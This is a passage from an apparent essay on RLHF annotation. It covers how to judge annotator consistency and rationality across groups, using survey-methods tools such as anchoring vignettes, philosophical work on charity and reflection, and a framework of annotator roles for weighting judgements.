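A difference in moral views could produce the same pattern. Suppose five requests concern self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. Gita thinks a chatbot should avoid the subject, so she rates all five at 90. Hugo rates them by how dangerous an answer would be, giving 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Gita has the higher average and a ratio of 0, while Hugo's ratio is close to 1 if his ratings of other subjects are equally spread out. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the harmfulness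 of the requests, so a high ratio may indicate careful reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five annotators and found that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators. Another 11 changed when they drew panels only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to combine the two, which total 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. They also report that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

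Changing 11% of verdicts would still matter for a safety system. But if many of the annotators resemble Gita and Hugo, the filter would remove people who judge each case separately, and the chatbot would refuse more requests as a result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Whether some groups are less consistent

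Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, online habits or psychological traits predicted the inconsistency ratio, and found no statistically significant predictor among them. About half of the variation that these traits did not explain came from differences between the themes of the requests, and only about a tenth came from lasting differences between annotators. This is a problem for any model that gives a person the same β for all themes.

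Moderate group differences remain possible. The estimate for gender is compatible with a ratio up to 0.09 higher for women than for men, which is about how far a typical annotator's ratio is from the average. PluriHarms also can't show whether countries differ, because all its annotators were in the United States. Ghafouri and colleagues report finding the same lack of predictors in PRISM, which covers 75 countries, but they publish the coefficients only for PluriHarms.

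Li and colleagues found that male, liberal and more educated annotators gave lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. All the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. These results give little support for assigning each demographic group its own level of noise.

### Predicting a person from their own answers

If a dataset has no repeated questions, a developer can look for a pattern in each person's answers instead. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) gave a language model ten of a person's judgements about whether online comments were offensive and had it predict that person's other judgements. If the model predicted poorly, the researchers treated the person as inconsistent and removed them.

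ARTICLE is designed to avoid deleting minority views. The paper gives the example of annotators from two warring countries who have to say which side is winning. If one country supplies most of the annotators, a filter based on agreement will remove those from the other country, but ARTICLE will keep them if their answers follow a pattern.

The method selects different people than CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by agreement. Dutta and colleagues had three language models each pick the less consistent half of the annotators of a YouTube comment dataset. About two thirds of the people picked by at least one of two models were picked by both, whereas chance would give one third. The overlap between a language model's picks and CrowdTruth's was only 16% to 20%.

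Dutta and colleagues then used the remaining annotators' labels to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents would find offensive. On the YouTube comments, predictions for Democrats had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.62 after filtering with ARTICLE and 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth. But the same language model did both the filtering and the predicting, so removing annotators it could not predict would probably raise its score whether or not they were careless. The filter also removed about 45% of the annotators, and Democrats were generally the most likely to remain.

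The language model may also miss a pattern that makes sense to the annotator. One supposedly inconsistent annotator marked a friendly comment about former art students as offensive, but not a comment about basketball that contained a racial slur. The first label looks like a mistake, but the second may not be, because the comment seems to be in African-American slang, in which that word is often friendly. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that language models may miss such cultural nuances. ARTICLE therefore assumes that the model can detect every group's distinctions equally well.

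### Mistakes that never vary

No consistency check can expose a bias that affects every answer in the same way. An annotator who marks every comment as offensive is perfectly predictable. Someone who picks the longer answer 95% of the time, whatever it contains, will repeat their choice 90.5% of the time and appear as reliable as Ana.

Rewording a question can expose a bias caused by its wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. But rewording the question will not expose a preference for long answers. To expose that, a developer would have to vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and then assume that the extra length has no value for the reader.

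Shared working conditions might also produce a bias that consistency checks miss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change which answers annotators prefer, for example by making them favour more intense emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data yet. If they are right, annotators working under the same conditions could shift together and still agree with one another and with their own recent answers. Asking annotators the same questions before and after their conditions change would help to test this. Without such a check, a developer comparing annotators who work for different contractors in two countries could mistake a workplace effect for a cultural difference.

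### Anchors for a scale

Comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A developer could separate the two by fixing the unit of reward, for example by asking whether each answer meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two standards are enough if judgements of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and spread s.

Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the comparisons unchanged. But suppose people also say whether an answer is acceptable, which requires a value of at least 0, and whether it is good, which requires at least 1. The share of people who say yes to each question shows how many spreads the average lies above that threshold. If these two numbers are z₁ and z₂, then:

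s = 1/(z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁

If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average judgement r and the noise s are both 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is 2, so r is still 1 but s halves to 0.5.

The paper assigns the spread to the answer rather than to the annotator. A developer could use the same algebra to estimate a separate average and spread for each group, where a smaller spread means a higher β. This would work only if the groups used the same thresholds. Suppose group Y calls an answer good only if it is worth at least 2. If r and s are both 1, then 84% of Y will call the answer acceptable and 16% will call it good. A developer who assumes that Y's threshold for "good" is 1 will calculate that r and s are both 0.5, so Y will appear to value the answer half as much and to judge it twice as consistently.

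The anchor labels in the paper's experiments came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the experiments do not test whether people share thresholds. The labels often improved the results. On one dataset, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from information about answer quality in the judge's labels rather than from fixing the unit. Such labels would also apply one judge's standard to everyone in a diverse population.

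### Rating the same described people

Survey researchers have long known that people use words such as "good" and "severe" differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but also report the most illness, and Americans report even more. These reports alone would suggest that Americans are the least healthy.

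King and colleagues propose anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale as they rate themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so any systematic difference in how groups rate them should come from how they use the scale. With two vignettes and a numerical scale, the correction in its simplest form is:

corrected value = (own rating − rating of lower vignette) / (rating of higher vignette − rating of lower vignette)

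For example, suppose Jin and Luis rate how much influence they and two imaginary people have over their government, from 0 to 100:

| Person rated | Jin's rating | Luis's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary person with little influence | 40 | 0 |
| Imaginary person with a lot of influence | 90 | 50 |
| Themselves | 50 | 40 |
| Themselves, after correction | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Jin gives herself a higher rating than Luis gives himself, but she is much closer to the person with little influence.

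King and colleagues found a reversal like this when they surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. Mexico had recently voted out its governing party, and China had nothing comparable. Yet Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The vignettes described five people without clean drinking water. One of them, Moses, cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. About 40% of Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. After the correction, Mexican respondents had more say than Chinese respondents.

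The method needs two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the people in the vignettes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of what the researchers are measuring. Vignette equivalence would fail if, for example, some respondents thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections.

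Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both assumptions with data from 52,388 people in ten countries and another 4,528 from an American survey. Response consistency held up fairly well, but vignette equivalence did not hold between countries or between social classes. Different groups seemed to think the same vignette described different levels of health. For instance, an annual visit to the doctor may suggest a healthy person's check-up in a rich country but a sick person's need for treatment in a poor one.

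Earlier researchers had mostly just checked whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. But two groups can agree on the order and still disagree about how far apart the vignettes are. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues used a stricter test of whether the distances between vignettes are the same in every group. This test required them to assume that one vignette meant the same thing to everyone.

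Vignettes can help measure how differently groups use a scale, even when they can't fully correct for those differences. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* (2023) uses them this way to study how people in nine European countries place themselves on a left-right scale.

A chatbot developer could have every annotator score the same two reference answers and correct their other scores with the same formula. This would make sense if the scores measured something factual, such as the number of errors in an answer. It is harder to justify if they measure how much people like an answer, because that depends on the reader, unlike the fact that Moses cannot vote. The βs of the lopsided groups X and Y depended on which feature the developer assumed both groups valued equally, and reference scores would not show which assumption was right.

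### Whether a question means the same thing to everyone

Vignette equivalence requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which is when a question or task means the same thing to every group that answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking which answer is more "helpful". One annotator may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may answer carefully and consistently, but if a developer fits one reward based on informativeness, the second and third annotators will get low βs because they answered a different question.

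Researchers look for such problems with tests of differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. They match people from two groups by their answers to questions assumed to be comparable, then check whether the matched people answer another question differently. If they do, that question may not measure the same thing in both groups.

The result can depend on which questions the researchers assume are comparable. Suppose two groups compare accurate answers with less accurate ones in four subjects, and the table gives their log-odds of choosing the accurate answer:

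| Group | Medicine | Law | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If medicine, law and cooking are comparable between the groups, Z has half of X's β and the travel questions work differently for Z. If travel is the comparable subject, the groups have the same β and the other three subjects work differently for Z. The first explanation requires only one unusual subject, but the second could still be true if, for example, Z interprets "better" as "kinder" in every subject except travel, where a wrong answer could make someone miss a train.

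King and colleagues describe two common ways to choose the comparable questions, and neither avoids the problem. Researchers can ask experts to name them, but the experts need some way of knowing which questions are comparable. Or they can compare each question with the average of all the others, but then each question is suspect in one test and part of the standard in the next. Also, if Z's log-odds were 1 in all four subjects, no question would stand out. Z might be less careful than X, or might interpret "better" differently in every subject.

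Interviews can show what people thought they were doing. For the most important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpreted the criteria and reached their judgements. They also recommend replacing "helpful" with more specific questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete or clearly written. If one group misunderstood the question, the developer should rewrite it before fitting a separate β for that group, because a new β would only reduce the group's influence.

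### Tasks with known goals

A developer who chooses the goal of a task knows the rewards and can measure the planner directly. Ghosal and colleagues fit β this way, and Shah and colleagues used known rewards to learn simulated people's biases. The results depend on whether people adopt the assigned goal.

Suppose the instructions for a two-player game tell each player to score as many points as possible. Imani can choose an option that gives her 3 points and her partner none, or one that gives her 1 point and her partner 1.5. Under the instructions, the first option is better by 2 points. Imani assumes her partner's points count too, so she considers the first option better by only 0.5. If her true β is 1, she will choose it 62% of the time. A developer who assumes she is following the instructions will calculate a β of 0.25.

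If people in Imani's culture usually make this assumption, the whole group will appear careless. The villagers who declined to tell Luria the colour of the bears also had their own idea of what the question required. Developers can ask participants to explain the goal in their own words before they start, and can use several goals. If Imani's β is 1 when she plays alone and 0.25 when she has a partner, concern for her partner explains the difference better than general carelessness does.

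Even if everybody understands the goal, a calibration task measures only how well they pursue it in that setting, so it is most useful when it closely resembles the real task. For example, a developer could ask annotators to find errors that an expert has planted in chatbot answers. That would measure how well each annotator notices errors, but not how much they care about accuracy compared with kindness.

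### Response times and second thoughts

Response times could help distinguish carelessness from indifference. A careless annotator is likely to answer everything quickly, while an attentive one will usually take longer when two answers are close in value. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast responses. A single cut-off for everyone would be unfair, though, because specialists may answer carefully in little time, and people reading in a second language may be slow even when they are careless. Comparing each person's time on hard questions with their time on easy ones would avoid some of this problem.

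A developer can also show people two answers that seem to conflict and ask whether they want to change either. Suppose Emil took $100 in one choice and chose to wait for $110 in the other. If he now says he should have waited both times, that is some evidence that taking the $100 was a mistake by his own standards. The evidence is weaker if he is only trying to please the person asking, and some groups may feel more pressure to do that than others. Emil may instead keep both answers, perhaps because he doesn't trust promises about tomorrow. In that case the developer has learned about a belief that his choices alone did not reveal.

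## Whose standard decides what counts as an error

Asking Emil whether he regrets taking the $100 makes him the judge of his own mistakes. A developer could instead judge him by a decision theory textbook, by what most annotators choose, or by company guidelines. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the standard cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, so somebody has to choose one. Critics of separate parameters for groups can object that everyone deserves the same presumption of good sense, or that scoring groups for rationality is itself unfair.

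### Charity towards every group

The first objection starts from the principle of charity, which holds that nobody can work out what someone believes and wants without assuming that they are mostly reasonable. Its second premise is that interpreters owe this assumption equally to every group. It seems to follow that all groups are equally rational, and that any difference in their choices comes from their values or beliefs. A developer could then let rewards differ between groups, but not β or any systematic bias.

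The philosopher Donald Davidson gives the best-known defence of the first premise in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He argues that something counts as a belief that it is about to rain partly because of how it connects to other attitudes and to action. Someone with this belief who wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If a person kept announcing rain and wanted to stay dry but never did anything about it, an observer would start to doubt that they believed it. Davidson concludes that whether a thinking creature is rational in general is not an empirical question. Nobody could discover a people whose choices had nothing to do with their desires, because there would be no grounds for saying what those desires were.

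Even if Davidson is right, charity sets a minimum level of rationality and does not make everyone equally rational. When one answer is better by 2 units, a person with a β of 0.8 picks it 83% of the time and a person with a β of 1.5 picks it 95% of the time. Both are mostly reasonable. Charity rules out a negative β across everything a person does, since that would describe someone who reliably pursues what they hate. It allows a negative β on a single task, because a person who has misread the instructions can be sensible everywhere else.

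Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). As quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, the rule is that an interpreter attributes "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances", meaning beliefs, desires and the like. This rule can explain mistakes as well as good sense. A developer who sees impatient choices from a country with high inflation should ask what they would choose if paid in that currency. A developer who sees erratic answers from the tenth hour of a shift should expect their own to be erratic too, and may give those answers a lower β. Its weakness is that it relies on the developer's imagination, which is least reliable for people whose lives are least like the developer's.

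Peter Winch went further in a 1964 paper about the Azande of central Africa, whose ideas about witchcraft the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in 1937. Azande held that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. One proven witch would therefore seem to make every man in his male line a witch, but Azande did not draw that conclusion. According to the *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch denied that these ideas were a quasi-scientific theory for explaining the world. On this view, a European who presses the ideas until they contradict one another has misunderstood them, and a developer who gives Azande a low β for failing a test on the logic of witchcraft makes the same mistake.

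But this argument doesn't show that the Azande were making no mistakes. H. O. Mounce, in a critique that shares Winch's title, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, points out that it shows only that Zande practices may make sense. Somebody still has to examine each practice. Winch himself was willing to call some magic in his own society irrational.

Some practices are easier to judge because outsiders share their aim. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) quotes a report that Azande treated epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush-monkey, whose jerky movements resemble a seizure. A parent who gives a child this remedy presumably wants the seizures to stop, so a system that learns from the parent's choices should infer that goal rather than a preference for burnt skull. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes rationalists as caught between relativism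 about logic and an imperialist habit of calling other people irrational. Judging each practice by what its followers are trying to achieve avoids choosing either position for a whole population.

### Errors that charity would hide

A strong enough principle of charity makes people rational by definition. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, cite experiments in which people bet badly. Critics often reply that the participants were playing for amusement or self-esteem. Perhaps some were, but if a critic can say this without evidence, no bet could ever count as a mistake. A financial assistant built on the same principle would help its users keep losing money, and nobody would have a reason to teach them to bet better.

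Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. They defend the middle one, which allows an observer to call people irrational only with an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead of following the standard. For example, people tend to say that a hospital with 15 births a day is no more likely than one with 45 to record an unusual proportion of boys. But more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and 7% at the larger one. Thagard and Nisbett consider this an error because researchers have evidence that people without training in statistics tend to fall back on more familiar kinds of reasoning that leave chance out.

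A low fitted β shows that a group's choices match the shared reward poorly, but not what its members are doing instead. By this standard, a developer would need further evidence to call the group less rational, such as signs that its members skim long answers or are reading in a second language.

Thagard and Nisbett also concede that charity is easier to justify for choices than for inferences, because a hidden belief or desire may explain almost any choice. Reward models learn mostly from choices. A developer should therefore be slower to see an error in somebody's preference for a gentle answer than in their arithmetic.

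One motive for charity is political, since people who are quick to call others irrational can seem elitist or ethnocentric. Thagard and Nisbett reply that equal political rights do not depend on equal reasoning, any more than on equal height. They add that refusing to see errors can itself be uncharitable, because if everyone reasons well, people who do harm must have bad motives. Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game is a mild example, since anyone using a method that ignores group differences in error could only conclude that White participants cared less about the other chef.

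### What a person would disown

A defender of charity could accept that people make errors but let each person decide which of their own choices are errors. On this view, a choice is a mistake only if the person would reject it on reflection. For example, a commuter who hits snooze and regrets it by breakfast has made a mistake by their own standard.

Davidson similarly holds that irrationality is always a conflict between a person's attitudes or actions and their own principles. He describes staying up late to argue about politics with a friend whose mind he knows he cannot change, and not even enjoying it. Arguing late at night is irrational for him only because it goes against his own judgement of what he should do.

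But people may not accept the principles that a critic says they have broken. Davidson imagines somebody choosing between three houses to rent, who prefers the large one to the medium one, the medium one to the small one, and the small one to the large one. When told that this is inconsistent, the person answers that that judgment rests on the critic's standards. Davidson replies that every creature capable of thought shares the basic standards of rationality, whether it knows this or not. But he admits that there is no definite list of them, and the ones he mentions, such as taking all the available evidence into account, are too general to settle most disputes about bias, for instance over how much more today should matter than next month.

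Stich thinks whether people share standards of reasoning is an empirical question, like whether they share a grammar. He describes experiments that pose a problem for the reflective test. In one, participants saw four cards, each with one half covered, and had to say which covered halves they needed to see to decide whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. The two most common wrong answers left out a card whose visible right half had no circle, even though a circle on its covered left half would break the rule. When the experimenters uncovered that half and there was a circle, many participants agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see the card.

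These people had a chance to reflect and did not disown their mistake. But the way a question is put affects how people answer it. When a similar problem was about whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp, 22 of 24 people solved it. A developer who relies on the reflective test therefore has to present the question in a form people can think about clearly.

Some errors may survive any amount of reflection. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) discusses gamblers who believe that throwing a seven with two dice becomes more likely each time they fail to throw one. He thinks that many of them would still accept this principle after careful thought, and notes that some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed it. The chance is one in six on every throw. A gambler who thinks a seven is due and stakes $1 to win $3 will lose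 an average of 33 cents each time. If the gambler still accepts the principle after reflection, the bet is not an error by the reflective test, even though the gambler came to win money.

Stich and Nisbett once proposed that a principle of reasoning is justified if experts in the relevant field would accept it on reflection. Stich still defended the idea in 1985 but had rejected it by 1988, because a community of experts could also come to endorse bad rules. Experts are still a great help with questions of probability, such as how dice will fall, but it is much less clear who would be an expert on how much to give a cousin. A developer who appointed one would be taking sides.

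### When groups reflect by different standards

Suppose Mara and Nico each plan to save $100 but give it to a cousin who asks for it on payday. People in Mara's community think over a decision by asking what they would have chosen alone and without pressure. People in Nico's ask whether they could defend the decision to their family. After careful reflection, Mara wishes she had kept the money, and Nico is glad he gave it away.

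By the reflective test, Mara made an error and Nico did not, although both acted on the same impulse. This is a good result if each has a personal assistant, because Mara's can remind her of her plan and Nico's can help him set money aside for relatives. Each assistant should learn from its own user whether giving was an error, since some of Mara's neighbours may be glad they gave.

The difficulty begins when a developer has to decide how everyone should reflect on their choices. If a survey asks people to imagine deciding alone, Nico may disown his gift too, and the developer may model his whole community as having a systematic bias towards relatives. If it asks them to imagine explaining the decision to their family, Mara may withdraw her regret. Whether a choice counts as an error then depends on the survey's wording, and the survey's designers probably have their own habits of reflection.

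Stich imagines two cultures that reason differently, each in a way that meets its own standards. Each culture's approval of its own reasoning gives nobody a reason to prefer one over the other. In *Epistemic relativism*, Stich writes that accounts based on reflective approval appear to be relativistic, because they can make one system of reasoning best for one group and another best for a different group.

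But he does not think all standards are equally good. Many people also want true beliefs, happiness, and the power to predict and control nature, and they can judge their standards by how well those standards serve these aims. The gambler's rule fails this test because it predicts dice badly and loses money for people who want to win it. Neither Mara's nor Nico's way of reflecting fails in a comparable way. A developer therefore has good reason to correct the gambler's rule in everyone who follows it. Careful reflection about the gifts leads to different answers, and no shared aim decides between them, so separate rewards are easier to justify than a bias parameter for Nico's community.

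### Group averages and unequal influence

The second objection would remain even if everyone agreed on what an error was. A developer who sets β by nationality, gender or religion, as Liu, Lu and Sun did with PRISM, judges people partly by how other members of their group answered. A careful annotator from a low-scoring group starts with a low β, and in their model she keeps it however well she answers. Careful young drivers make the same complaint about car insurance, because they pay for other young drivers' crashes.

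A low β also reduces a group's influence over a system its members may have to use, which matters if they want something different from everyone else.

Fitting a separate β to each person solves only the problem of judging people by their group. If the model still assumes that everyone shares one reward, members of a minority who choose carefully but have different tastes could each get a low β, even if the developer collected no demographic data. The minority would lose as much influence as it would with a group β, and the developer would be less likely to notice because there would be no coefficient for that group.

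Partial pooling brings back some of that problem. For example, the average for Dina's group pulled her estimated β down from 1.2 to 0.9. If the developer instead pooled everyone towards an overall average of 1, with the same weight on her own answers, her estimate would be 1.05. Other people's answers would still affect it, but in the same way as for any other annotator with as few labels. Accuracy would probably fall only slightly where demographic traits explain as little as Raj found in PRISM.

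Using a single β for everyone to avoid these problems can also favour one group over another. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 unit and have a β of 1. The other 40% prefer answer B by 2 units but have a β of 0.5, because they are reading in a second language. Each group picks its favourite 73% of the time. If the developer assumes that everyone has a β of 1, both preferences appear to be 1 unit strong, and A appears better on average by 0.2 units. With the correct βs, B is better by 0.2 units, so the minority should have got its preferred answer.

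A parameter fitted to everybody's data will mostly reflect the habits of whoever supplied most of the data, whether it is β or a correction for a systematic bias. For example, a single correction for impatience, estimated mainly from people with stable currencies, would treat other people's sensible distrust of delayed payments as a bias. A shared β doesn't always favour the majority, though. The careful minority with different tastes had slightly too much influence under a single β, and too little when it had its own.

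There is also no neutral way to compare how much different people care. Davidson discusses a proposal by the philosopher Frederick Schick to assign one number to everyone's best outcome and another to everyone's worst. This resembles the conventions that gave groups X and Y different βs. Davidson regards the proposal as a decision about how to treat people fairly, since no behaviour shows that the numbers are right. He thinks people inevitably use their own values to work out what others want, and that this makes comparison possible. If he is right, developers who compare two groups are applying their own values, which neither group chose.

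### What the annotators are for

Whether giving an annotator's opinion a low weight wrongs them depends partly on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the first role, annotators stand in for the designers, who do not have time to judge every answer, and should answer as the designers would. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT this way, and when hiring annotators it used agreement with its researchers on at least 75% of test comparisons as a flexible threshold.

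In the second role, annotators provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category because the company mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement.

In the third role, annotators have authority. A representative group decides how the system should behave, like a small legislature, and the developer has a reason to follow the decision even when disagreeing with it. Coyne's examples include jury learning, a 2022 method that requires a developer to state which groups should determine a result, and in what proportions.

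Coyne applies this distinction to how developers select annotators, check their work and combine their answers. It also helps to decide what to do with a separate β:

| Role of the annotators | Example of a question | Suitable use of a separate β |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Give more weight to people who answer as the designers would |
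| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Give more weight to people who are right more often |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Correct for slips, then count each group by its share of the community |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Keep votes equal, and treat signs of carelessness as a reason to improve the question |

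Reliability weights suit the first role well, as long as nobody calls them measures of rationality, because someone with excellent judgement may still be a poor substitute for OpenAI's researchers if their tastes differ.

The case is just as strong for questions of fact. Suppose three people judge independently whether a dose is correct, and their past answers show that one is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right 79% of the time, while following the first person alone will be right 90% of the time. The developer should measure this accuracy against checked answers rather than against the majority. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation may be the only ones who can see how something would harm them. If the developer scored them by agreement, their judgments would count for less because they had noticed what everyone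 else missed.

Giving less weight to a group whose answers are unreliable distorts the result when the aim is to find out what a community thinks. Suppose 90% of people in one group find a phrase offensive, and that group makes up 30% of the community. Only 20% of everyone else finds it offensive, so the true share across the community is 41%. If a confusing form leads people in the smaller group to tick the wrong box 20% of the time, their recorded rate falls from 90% to 74%, and the overall figure falls to 36%. Halving the group's weight because it is unreliable would lower the overall figure further, to about 30%. If the developer knows the error rate from test questions, they can instead calculate the group's true rate as (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2), which is 90%, and count the group at its full 30%.

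Reliability weights are least suitable when annotators serve as an authority. Coyne argues that no annotator has authority alone, and that a panel acquires it because its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. If a minority makes up 40% of a panel and the developer weights its votes by a β half the size of the majority's, the minority has only 25% of the voting power, and the panel no longer represents the population. The developer can still remove bots and duplicate votes, since those do not belong to any member of the panel. Thagard and Nisbett's point about political rights also applies, because a person's claim to an equal vote does not depend on how well they reason.

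Coyne considers it inconsistent to give annotators authority while selecting them for agreement with the designers. This practice can also mislead the public about who is responsible. If a company announces that a representative panel chose its chatbot's behaviour, but has reduced the influence of members who disagreed with its staff, the company still largely made the choice itself.

An unclear role can also lower people's βs. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that these instructions didn't make clear whether annotators should apply company policy, their own views or their community's standards. As with annotators who understand "helpful" differently, careful people could then get a low β because the developer's instructions were unclear.

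Coyne therefore recommends collecting and combining judgements separately for each kind of question. The developer could then weight judgements about doses by each person's checked record of accuracy without affecting anyone's say on politics. The developer would still have to decide what to do when the results conflict, such as when the community finds an accurate medical answer offensive. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, calls for the designers' judgement, evidence, or a representative group with the authority to settle it.
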